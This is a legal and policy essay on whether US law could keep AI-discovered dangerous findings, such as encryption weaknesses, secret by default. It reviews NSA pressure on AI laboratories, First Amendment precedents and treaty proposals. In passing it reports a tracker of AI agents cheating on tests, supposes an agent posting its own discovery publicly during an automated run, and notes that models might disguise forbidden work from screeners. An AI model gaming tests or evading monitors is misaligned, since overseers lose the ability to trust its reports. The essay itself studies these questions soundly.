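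Goldwasser (2026), an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted part of the case for control in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She welcomed closer coordination between laboratories, cryptographers and security agencies, and thought researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, allowing time for repairs. But she distinguished careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself. She argued that mathematics does not stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories, and that people trust encryption because it has survived determined attempts to break it. Her article states that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's reputation.

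Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement and agreed that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument would be odd if the companies had just slowed their own research at the government's request. Reuters interpreted the statement as a hint of tension behind the scenes.

Soghoian put the objection more bluntly, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He expected foreign AI companies to do whatever research Americans could not. The cryptographer Matt Blaze had made a similar point on 30 November, before anyone reported the NSA's role. Blaze (2026) wrote that cryptography improves through new and sometimes disruptive discoveries, and that nobody can declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers.

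The strength of this objection depends on how far behind foreign laboratories are. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and apply to cryptography, the pause used up about two thirds of the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a laboratory with a capable model can reach such results without stealing them. But both companies have models well ahead of most competitors, and they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

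*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that restrictions would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro cited two past cases to question the government's judgment. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys. NIST then withdrew the standard.

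These cases are good evidence that outsiders should be able to examine encryption the government promotes, but weaker evidence about 2026, when the NSA responded to the companies' reports by urging people to replace vulnerable systems. They still show why cryptographers hesitate to let the agency decide what they may read. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks foreign ones, so it can benefit when a weakness stays secret. Soghoian wanted NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government, and wanted outside cryptographers to get briefings they were free to discuss.

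Goldwasser's distinction seems the best guide on the present evidence. Fear of theft is a good reason to guard a finding about a system in use and to delay publishing its details. It is a weaker reason to stop the research, since a pause would not protect the findings laboratories already have, and rivals may not pause.

### When a request becomes unlawful pressure

The government may ask a company to keep quiet, and the company may agree. But officials violate the First Amendment if they use threats to secure silence they could not lawfully order. The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963).

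Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but it wrote to distributors on official paper, listing titles it considered objectionable for readers under eighteen. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them of its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. It also sent the lists to the police. Max Silverstein, the wholesale distributor for several publishers in most of the state, received at least 35 notices. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done in response. Silverstein stopped taking orders for the listed books and returned his unsold copies to the publishers.

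The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could ignore. Justice Brennan answered that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court treated the notices as a system of prior restraint with none of the safeguards a court would provide. It let the publishers sue even though the commission had pressured their distributor.

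The Court did not forbid private talks between officials and distributors. Officials may, for example, help a distributor comply with a valid law. That exception would be of limited use to the NSA. An official could properly warn a laboratory that export rules might restrict what it may tell its foreign staff about unpublished work. But those rules generally exclude published information, and no known law makes a privately discovered weakness secret.

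The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that her department would be less interested in their other breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the risks to their reputation. The justices ruled unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment.

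Justice Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade others to reject it, but may not coerce private companies into suppressing it. A court asks whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse action. It considers the official's words and tone, any power the official has over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences, but no single factor decides the case.

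Suppose an NSA official calls the laboratory whose model found the flaw in the banks' cipher. The official asks it to hold its paper for the six months the banks need to replace the cipher, and makes clear that the laboratory is free to refuse. This is persuasion, but if the official adds that a cooperative laboratory can expect a quicker review of its next model, the request begins to look like a threat to delay that model if the laboratory refuses.

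On the public evidence, the requests of 2026 look more like the first version. The companies went to the government themselves and described the relationship as consultation, Altman endorsed the government's role, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. The companies also had their own reasons to keep the findings quiet, since no company wants to be responsible for helping criminals read bank traffic.

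The context points the other way. Government export controls had already forced Anthropic to disable two models in June, and the NSA's director decides which models the June executive order covers. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A company in that position might hear a threat in even a very polite request, like the Rhode Island commission's, which thanked Silverstein for his cooperation. It might also praise the government in public for the same reason.

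*Bantam Books* applies fairly directly if the NSA asked for a paper to be withheld, because that request concerns speech. A request to stop running a model on code-breaking problems concerns research, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects that. The government could also argue that it wanted to keep technical details from attackers, whereas Vullo was allegedly punishing a group for its political views. The books in *Bantam Books* were not chosen for their politics either, but a judge might give more weight to a security reason than to the commission's opinion of popular novels.

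Someone would still have to sue, and the companies have little reason to because they need the government's goodwill. A researcher whose employer shelved a paper would be somewhat like the publishers in 1963, who depended on a company that the government pressured. But the Supreme Court made such suits harder in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Social media users had complained that federal officials pushed platforms to remove their posts, and the Court dismissed the case because the users had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgment, was likely to cause them future harm. Anthropic and OpenAI had their own strong reasons for secrecy, and the messages that might show what the NSA said to them are not public.

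## What a default-secrecy rule for AI findings would cover

No American law makes AI findings secret from the moment of creation, and no bill or official proposal made public by early December 2026 appears to call for this. The most detailed proposals for secrecy are in three papers written or co-written by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The papers are about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking.

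All three papers cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but their proposals would mostly restrict research that makes models more capable. A default-secrecy rule would instead cover findings about what models can already do. Anyone drafting one could borrow the papers' mechanisms but would need a new definition of the information to be restricted.

### Classifying AI research by statute

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered requiring official approval before a developer releases a model and classifying AI research, but endorsed neither policy as a priority. Under the classification policy, Congress would give agencies the power to classify discoveries, including those made outside government, that advance the building of models. Researchers could publish once the government had declassified their work. Anyone who published sooner would face much the same consequences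 as someone who published other classified information.

Mark and Scher do not say clearly when secrecy would start. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which they take as their model, information is secret without any agency having to decide that it should be. If an agency had to classify each AI result, it could not do so until it learned of the result.

Mark and Scher think the nuclear precedent fits because AI chips resemble fissile material and advances in algorithms resemble nuclear science. They also suggest that secrecy may have helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which only nine states are known to have. But they accept that the comparison is weaker in one respect, because a bomb-maker needs materials that the public cannot get, while anyone can share AI research, and even start developing AI, on a personal computer. They conclude that keeping such research secret would take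 a robust classification scheme. The same facts could equally be a reason to expect that research would leak despite the scheme.

Mark and Scher think Congress would have to authorize a secrecy scheme. The Supreme Court now expects an agency to show clear authority from Congress before it regulates a question of major economic or political importance, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers. President Biden used the Defense Production Act for his order on AI, but the Act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher doubt that it could support a secrecy scheme.

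Rulemaking is also slow. For a significant new regulation, White House review can take 90 days, public comment one to two months or more, and final review another 90 days. Getting approval to collect information from laboratories can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures because a definition could be out of date before it took effect. But the exemption would also remove public comment, which is how outsiders tell an agency that its definition covers too much.

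### Restricting research by treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that developers may use to train a model. They argue that this limit would not hold by itself, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. Article VIII therefore restricts four kinds of research:

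- training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computing they need
- methods for training models across scattered sites, or for getting around the limits in other ways
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each member country, would classify this research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The division could change the definitions, and researchers could ask it to clarify them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

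The ban on doing research goes beyond the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act, under which a private engineer may apparently create and keep Restricted Data. Scher and colleagues cite Restricted Data as a precedent for restricting whole subjects in advance. They also conclude that, because private people can create such data, even by accident, some agency must be able to make everyday decisions about its boundaries. Article IX would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the boundary and give them a secure way to report restricted discoveries they had made inadvertently. A default-secrecy rule would need a similar arrangement.

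Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor the field partly because few people can advance it. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A rule about findings would have to cover these larger groups, because a person can discover something dangerous using a model they could not have built.

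### Checking papers before publication

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether researchers are obeying a treaty that restricts their work, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations. It deliberately leaves open which research governments should restrict.

One of the 28 is prepublication review, in which high-risk laboratories and researchers would submit their results to inspectors, who would check for restricted research before publication, perhaps using automated classifiers to save time. This resembles the NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, except that it would be mandatory. Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents, and notes that researchers in sensitive areas could no longer work in public code repositories. Laboratories would also register their plans before starting,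 mainly to prevent people from doing restricted research by accident.

Scher admits that it is inherently hard to predict what research will lead to. Small experiments are also very hard to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half the new algorithms behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Officials could also misuse the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

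Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That guess is about people deciding whether to start a forbidden project, so it is a poor guide to whether someone who has already accidentally discovered a dangerous fact would keep it secret.

### Bills and official statements

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary contains no ban on publishing research and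 no requirement to keep the agency's findings secret.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses that November. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation became much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature.

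The NSA's reported proposals on encryption research come closer to default secrecy. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, notes that the government often requires clearances for company staff who do sensitive government work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Still, the proposals cover only one field, and a first look at a finding would not in itself make it secret. VandeHei compared the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", but as far as has been reported, that scrutiny affects which models companies release, not what they may say about them.

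### A model rule

Nobody has proposed the following rule. It is a hypothetical draft, with two versions of the category so that their effects can be compared.

1. Category. *Broad wording:* all data concerning the ability of an AI model to attack computer systems, break encryption, help make weapons, manipulate people or evade human control. *Narrow wording:* technical details, obtained by using or testing an AI model, that would be enough for a skilled person to break widely used encryption, disable critical infrastructure or make a weapon capable of mass casualties.
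2. Moment of capture. The information is secret as soon as a person or machine records it, whether or not anyone has read it.
3. Persons bound. Everyone who has the information must keep it secret, whatever their nationality or employer. They may share it with colleagues in the same organisation who need it to assess or repair the danger.
4. Release. Anyone who recognises that they hold such information must report it to the agency within seven days. The agency must decide within 30 days whether to release it. The information stays secret until the agency does.
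5. Penalty. Anyone who discloses the information without permission, with reason to believe that it falls within the category, faces up to ten years in prison.

The broad wording borrows "all data concerning" from the nuclear definition. The deadline for a decision has no counterpart in the Atomic Energy Act.

### Defining the category

The nuclear definition works tolerably well because it names a physical subject. A general-purpose model's abilities do not divide so clearly by subject, since the skill that lets it repair a program also lets it find the program's weak points. Under the broad wording, an ordinary test of programming ability might count as data about attacking computers. A developer would also need permission to announce that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, because that result is still data concerning the model's ability to do so.

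The narrow wording avoids most of this but is harder to apply, because it depends on what a skilled person could do with the details. A method that works only with one laboratory's secret model is of little use to outsiders and probably falls outside the category. If a comparable model becomes free to download a year later, the same method might fall inside it, but by then thousands of people will have read the paper.

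Congress could limit the rule to findings about unreleased models, which would at least let researchers know when it might apply to them. However, this limit would leave out equally dangerous findings made with released models, such as a flaw in a bank's cipher that a customer finds using a model already on sale.

### When the finder does not know

Suppose a laboratory's model proposes a shortcut for attacking a common cipher. The researchers suspect a mistake, and checking takes them three weeks and the help of two outside cryptographers. The rule covers the shortcut only if it works, in which case it was secret from the first day and the researchers broke the rule by showing it to the cryptographers. But they can't find out whether it works without finishing the evaluation that the rule restricts. A chemical recipe would raise the same problem, because someone may have to test it before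 anyone can say whether it works.

The executive order on classification imposes provisional secrecy on government contractors, and a similar clause for AI researchers could be a compromise. It would require them to protect a result once they had good reason to think it dangerous, and would let them consult approved outside experts in the meantime. This seems more workable than secrecy at creation, but it would not bind a researcher who failed to see the danger, which is the case a born-classified rule is meant to cover.

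### Secrets that a model generates

An AI model can also produce a secret when no person is present. Suppose a laboratory leaves its model working on 5,000 programming problems overnight, and one of the transcripts contains a working attack on a hospital's control system. By morning, automatic processes have copied the transcript to a backup in another country and to an outside company's monitoring service. No one has committed a crime, because no one has read the transcript and therefore no one had reason to believe it was secret. But it is now stored in several places that no security officer has approved.

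A cautious laboratory would have to protect every transcript from a capable model, and so most of its daily work. It could instead use another model to screen the transcripts. Scher proposes similar screening to detect forbidden research, but warns that users or models might disguise their work. Screening would also create a new risk, because the flagged transcripts would gather the laboratory's most dangerous results in one place, making them easier for an intruder to find.

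The model itself is also a problem, because if it found a flaw once, it can probably find it again for anyone who asks the right question. Under the broad wording, its weights are arguably secret data about its own abilities, so selling access to the model might count as disclosure. Under the narrow wording, the weights probably fall outside the category because they contain no technical details a person could read, so a laboratory could be forbidden to publish a flaw while it sold a model able to rediscover it. In that case, safeguards on what the model will do for customers would matter more than keeping the paper secret.

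### Foreign staff and outside users

The person who makes the discovery may be a foreign national. The model rule lets such a researcher keep working and confide in colleagues. Security officials would probably object, but requiring a clearance instead might exclude the only people who understood the result.

Under either approach, a researcher who returned home would still have the knowledge, and American prosecutors would need another government's help to enforce the duty of secrecy. A company with laboratories in several countries would also have to follow each country's secrecy and employment laws. Export rules can already require a licence to show unpublished controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States, so Congress would have to say which rule prevails.

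The rule would also bind people outside the industry. A student who asked a commercial model to check some code could receive secret information without ever having heard of the law. The permission to share with colleagues would not help the student or an independent researcher, who may have no colleagues to consult.

### Release and results found abroad

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, an AI agency would need expert reviewers, in subjects from cryptography to virology, and automated runs could produce far more reports for it to review than people do. Under the model rule, information stays secret even if the agency misses its deadline, so the deadline has little effect. If Congress instead ended the secrecy when the deadline passed, a busy agency might release something dangerous by falling behind.

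Foreign discoveries make this harder. Anthropic and OpenAI found their encryption weaknesses separately, and they noted in a joint statement, published by Anthropic, that "American labs are not the only research labs". The agency would have to guess whether a foreign laboratory already had a result, because keeping it secret in America does little good if attackers elsewhere know it and defenders do not.

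If a foreign laboratory then published the flaw, the rule as drafted would still forbid the American finders to discuss it, even with the people trying to repair it. An exception for published information would solve this, though someone could abuse it by leaking a secret anonymously abroad and then quoting the leak. The agency might also release the American version and thereby confirm a foreign paper whose accuracy was in doubt. The exception seems worth these risks, because secrecy protects very little once attackers can read the details.

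### The penalty

The lesser offence in the Atomic Energy Act requires reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The model rule requires only reason to believe that the information falls within the category, which is easier to prove. With the broad wording, this standard would expose almost anyone who discussed a model's abilities to prosecution. The narrow wording could protect people who never evaluate their results, since they may have no reason to believe that those results fall within the category.

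A prison sentence also makes little sense if an AI agent posts its own discovery on a public website during an automated run. The company may have been careless, but perhaps no individual had the required belief. A workable rule would need to separately require companies to take reasonable precautions, and fine those that did not. Sanders and Casar's bill also treats companies separately, but far more harshly, with a "corporate death penalty" that presumably means dissolving the company.

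### Four results from 2026

The encryption weaknesses are an obvious test of the two wordings. The other three results are less like traditional military secrets.

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which usually takes specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to five targets. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, shows how often AI agents cheated across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent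 of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

| Result | Secret under the broad wording? | Secret under the narrow wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption weaknesses | Yes, including the fact that they exist | Only details that are enough to break a cipher |
| Protein designs | Probably | No, unless a design could serve as a weapon |
| Persuasion study | Yes | No |
| Cheating rates | Probably | No |

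The protein result probably falls under the broad wording because a model that can design a protein to bind a chosen target might help someone design a toxin as well as a medicine. The narrow wording would leave OpenAI free to publish unless one of the designs was itself dangerous. Article VIII of the proposed treaty would probably allow the protein designs, as applied research, but restrict any major training advance that had enabled a general-purpose model to produce them.

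The persuasion study is secret under the broad wording only because the list includes manipulating people. Congress could not have stopped the British institutions from publishing it, but because the model rule has no exception for published information, an American newspaper that reported the study would be disclosing a secret.

The cheating rates would be secret if faking results counted as evading human control. An official could reasonably say it does, because an agent that fakes its results is getting around its instructions. Astra's good score and Flash's bad one would then both be secret, so customers could not compare them. Anyone with access to the same models could produce the same secret information by repeating the tests.

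For the encryption weaknesses, the broad wording would cover even the companies' joint statement. According to VandeHei, the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The wording would cover that forecast too, because it concerns a model's ability.

The narrow wording would let the companies warn the public, but it might not cover the weaknesses themselves. Nobody outside a small group knows whether the details are enough to break anything. If they are not, the narrow rule would not cover the discovery that worried the NSA most. Congress could cover that discovery by changing "enough for" to "of material help to". But this change would also cover many partial results that cryptographers routinely publish, and researchers would again have to guess which of their findings were secret.

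## Whether the rule would survive the First Amendment

Suppose Congress has enacted the model rule, and the agency refuses to let the laboratory whose model found the flaw in the banks' cipher publish the finding. If the researchers asked a court to strike the rule down, they would almost certainly win under the broad wording. They would probably also win under the narrow wording, but mainly because of how the draft handles delay, court review and published information, all of which Congress could change.

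### Whether a finding is speech

A paper that explains the flaw in words and equations is speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about companies that sold records of doctors' prescriptions, the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. A laboratory therefore doesn't lose protection just because it hopes to profit from its research. Mark and Scher think courts may protect commercial AI research less than academic research. They could be right about a test score in an advertisement, but a technical paper isn't an advertisement just because a company publishes it.

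It also matters little that a model found the flaw. Mark and Scher expect courts to deny models speech rights but protect what people say with a model's help. Readers have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. A transcript nobody has read may have no speaker, but the First Amendment applies once someone wants to share it.

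Source code can also be speech, as the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger*, but courts allow more regulation of what a program does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit recognised that code can be both expressive and functional, and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Mark and Scher list several later cases that the government won on similar reasoning. In one, a court let prosecutors charge an engineer with exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. Courts might apply the same reasoning to a law aimed only at working attack programs. The government would have trouble using it to defend the model rule, which covers both programs and written explanations because of what someone could learn from them.

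Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody discusses trillions of them number by number, whereas engineers do discuss training algorithms with one another. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. The panel actually gave no opinion on object code, and the court later withdrew the decision. Their conclusion is still plausible for a company that ships weights to customers. It is weaker for a researcher who posts a small model's weights so that others can check a result, since the researcher is using them to communicate with other scientists.

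### A licence and a criminal ban

The model rule restrains speech in advance, which makes the agency a licensing board, and also punishes people who speak without permission.

Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would create a "classic prior restraint", which the government could justify only with hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They add that a classification label alone restrains nobody, because in the Pentagon Papers case the restraint began only when the government went to court. That is true of ordinary classification, which does not forbid newspapers from publishing. But the model rule binds everyone from the start, much as Maryland's film law restrained Ronald Freedman without an injunction.

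Congress could delete the release procedure and keep only the criminal penalty. That might avoid the rule against prior restraint, but a court would still apply strict scrutiny, and the law would be harder to defend because researchers would no longer have any lawful way to publish.

The researchers could challenge the rule before publishing. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010, reprinted by Justia), the Supreme Court let people challenge a criminal law in advance because they faced a credible threat of prosecution.

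### Who is challenging the rule

The government can bind its own staff most easily, as *Snepp* shows. Contractors are in much the same position for work under the contract, because the government owns or controls the results and the contractor has signed a promise. The model rule would probably be valid for both groups to the extent that it covers what they learn on the job. An employee's private weekend experiment is closer to independent research.

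A laboratory that has accepted classified test results from the NSA has less freedom to discuss those results than to discuss its own. The Ninth Circuit drew this distinction in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), relying partly on *Butterworth v. Smith*, which protected a grand jury witness's right to disclose information he had "acquired on his own".

Independent researchers have promised the government nothing and received nothing from it. They include academics, students who ask a commercial model to check some code, and most laboratory staff when they test their own company's models. The model rule treats them all the same way it treats a CIA officer. A court could uphold the rule for government staff but forbid its use against independent researchers, the people it would mainly be meant to restrict.

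### Proof of direct and immediate harm

Test scores, reports of cheating and most other capability findings could not come close to meeting Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

The flaw in the banks' cipher is a better candidate. If criminals could use the published details immediately and the banks needed six months to replace the cipher, a judge might well order the researchers to wait. But the government would need evidence about this flaw and these banks. When it announced the real encryption weaknesses of December 2026, it said they posed no immediate and widespread threat. A researcher's lawyers would quote that statement. The government would reply that the threat was remote only because the details were still secret, and that would be a fair answer if the government could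 prove it.

The damage must also come from the publication. In *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart* (1976), a case about press coverage before a criminal trial, Justice Powell wrote that a judge must find that "the actual publicity to be restrained" poses a clear threat to the trial's fairness. If judges applied the same idea to AI, the government could not rely on the danger of the model itself, which customers may already be using, or on an attack that a foreign laboratory has found independently.

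Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that the government could meet this test, partly because AI had not yet demonstrated destructive power comparable to the bomb's. Models have since found weaknesses in encryption that people use, so a government lawyer could now point to a real discovery instead of a forecast. This helps with one category of finding, but it proves nothing about persuasion or cheating, and it would not justify making a whole subject secret before anyone has examined the results.

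It is less certain that a court would apply Stewart's test at all. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, where Ninth Circuit precedent binds federal judges. When Twitter asked for a standard higher than strict scrutiny, the Ninth Circuit refused, citing its earlier ruling that the Pentagon Papers case did not require one. But Twitter's case involved information that had come from the government, and the court said the restriction was not "a classic prior restraint". A ban on publishing a laboratory's own discovery would be much closer to one. The researchers would have a good argument for Stewart's test, but they should also prepare to win under strict scrutiny.

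### Strict scrutiny

Strict scrutiny applies if the rule is content-based, and the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) helps determine whether it is. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of the video app's American operation or, in effect, see it banned. The Court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because it aimed to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, regardless of what they said in their videos. TikTok could not have avoided the law by showing different videos, but a researcher can avoid the model rule by leaving out the dangerous page, so the rule plainly depends on content.

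The argument would then be about narrow tailoring, and *Twitter* shows both how the government might succeed and why this rule would probably fail.

Federal law lets companies report the number of secret national security demands they receive only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, and Twitter wanted to publish more precise figures. The FBI argued that exact figures would show enemies which services it was watching and which were safe for them to use. The judges read three rounds of classified and unclassified statements from officials, including an analysis of the harm that Twitter's report would do, and found the restriction narrow enough for the First Amendment.

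They relied on an earlier case about the orders that forbid companies to reveal a single such demand. The Ninth Circuit had upheld that law because officials had to analyse each recipient's situation, its standards were "narrow, objective, and definite", and a court could check whether secrecy was still necessary. The model rule makes a finding secret before any official has looked at it. The secrecy has no end date, and the draft gives no court a role in ending it. Only the narrow wording supplies a fairly definite standard.

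The narrow wording has a different weakness. A laboratory might have to hide a flaw while selling access to a model that can find it again, and a law that leaves out much of the danger may not serve its stated purpose. The government could answer, as it did in *TikTok*, that Congress need not solve a whole problem at once. That answer would be more convincing if Congress also required companies to stop their models from helping customers attack the same cipher.

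### Vagueness and overbreadth

*Holder* contains the Supreme Court's fullest recent explanation of how the vagueness doctrine applies in a national security case about speech. The case concerned a law against knowingly giving "material support" to foreign groups that the State Department has designated as terrorist. The law counts "training" and "expert advice or assistance" as support. The Humanitarian Law Project and others wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. Among other things, they argued that they could not tell what the law forbade.

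A criminal law is too vague if it does not give an ordinary person fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech. The justices compared the words of the material-support law with "annoying" and "indecent", which earlier courts had found too subjective in criminal laws. The law's word "training" was clearer, and Congress had defined it as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. The law also applied only to people who knew about the group's terrorism or its designation.

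The model rule requires only "reason to believe" that information falls within the category. The broad wording would probably be too vague, because researchers would have to guess what counts as manipulating people or evading human control, and officials could choose whom to prosecute from almost everyone who evaluates models.

The narrow wording is more defensible. A researcher may not know whether a suspected flaw really breaks the cipher, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact must be proved, not merely when that fact is hard to establish. "Enough for a skilled person to break widely used encryption" identifies a fact, though lawyers could argue at length about "skilled" and "widely used". Under *Holder*, people whose own conduct is clearly illegal also cannot complain that the law is unclear for others. A laboratory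 that had already broken the banks' cipher would therefore lose on vagueness, though a graduate student with half a proof might win.

People can separately challenge a law as overbroad because of how it affects others' speech. A court can strike down the entire law if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may validly restrict. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a law against depictions of animal cruelty because its wording could also cover hunting videos.

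The broad wording of the model rule covers the persuasion study, the cheating rates and much else that could hardly cause serious harm, so an overbreadth challenge would probably be the quickest way to defeat it. The narrow wording mostly covers details that could do great damage, and a court would be more likely to judge it case by case. Its worst feature is that it has no exception for published information. Textbooks and old papers may already describe how to break a weak cipher that many people still use, but the rule would forbid anyone who obtained those details with a model's help from repeating them.

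### Delay and access to a court

The model rule lacks the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The information stays secret if the agency misses its 30-day deadline, and the agency does not have to go to court or prove anything.

The draft allows people to share a secret finding only with colleagues who need it to assess or repair the danger. That excludes lawyers, so a researcher who wanted to sue could commit a crime by telling their own lawyer what they hoped to publish. This is easy to fix, but it shows how automatic secrecy can unintentionally obstruct the courts.

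The Ninth Circuit held in *Twitter* that *Freedman*'s exact procedures do not apply to information a company receives in confidence from the government. The Second Circuit had held in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008) that they did apply, at least as the law then stood, to orders forbidding companies to reveal secret demands for data. The disagreement should not matter to independent researchers, whose findings do not come from the government. Even the Ninth Circuit distinguished the secrecy in *Twitter* from censorship because the government had supplied the information.

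*Twitter* also shows how long a challenge can take. Twitter sent the FBI its draft report in April 2014, received an answer in September, and sued four weeks later. The appeals court ruled in March 2023. The court thought the delay was justified because the judges had to work through classified evidence. After nearly nine years, a capability finding would be mainly of historical interest.

### The government's best case

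The government would first argue that a rule passed by Congress and signed by the President would have the statutory backing that Justice White found missing in the Pentagon Papers case. *Today's Court Decision on The Material Support Statute* (Pildes, 2010) described *Holder* as a case in which both branches had supported the policy. Pildes had long argued that difficult terrorism policies are constitutionally strongest when Congress and the executive agree on them.

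The government would then ask the court to trust its assessment of the danger. In *Holder*, it could not prove that lessons in international law would lead to an attack. The Court voted six to three to accept the judgment of Congress and the State Department that any such help would benefit the groups' terrorism. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that conclusions in this field must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". In *TikTok*, the justices quoted the same passage and accepted that China might use the app's data even if it had not yet done so. An agency that employs the country's best codebreakers could expect similar deference when it predicts what an enemy would do with a flaw.

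Mark and Scher use *Holder* to argue that a court need not wait for an imminent attack, and that releasing a dangerous model openly would help attackers much as material support helps terrorists. They are defending the licensing of models, but a government lawyer could adapt their argument to research.

The government could also argue that instructions for an attack differ from opinions, because people can't refute a working attack on a hospital the way they can a bad political argument. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach people to make bombs or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them for a violent federal crime. The rule's narrow wording covers similar material and leaves everyone free to argue about AI policy.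 Published instructions also can't be recalled, so imprisoning the publisher afterwards wouldn't help the victims.

This is a serious argument, and a judge who had just read a classified briefing on a working biological weapon would probably find it persuasive.

### The case for the researchers

The researchers' best answer comes from *Holder* itself. The law in that case covered only speech to designated groups, under their direction or in coordination with them. Roberts wrote that, most importantly, Congress had not restricted independent advocacy. He added that the Court was "in no way" suggesting that a regulation of independent speech would be valid, even if the speech helped terrorists. A scientist who posts a paper publicly is speaking independently, so the decision helps the government much less than its language about deference suggests. Mark and Scher do not discuss this reservation,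 and it weakens their comparison with open release, where a developer also publishes to everyone.

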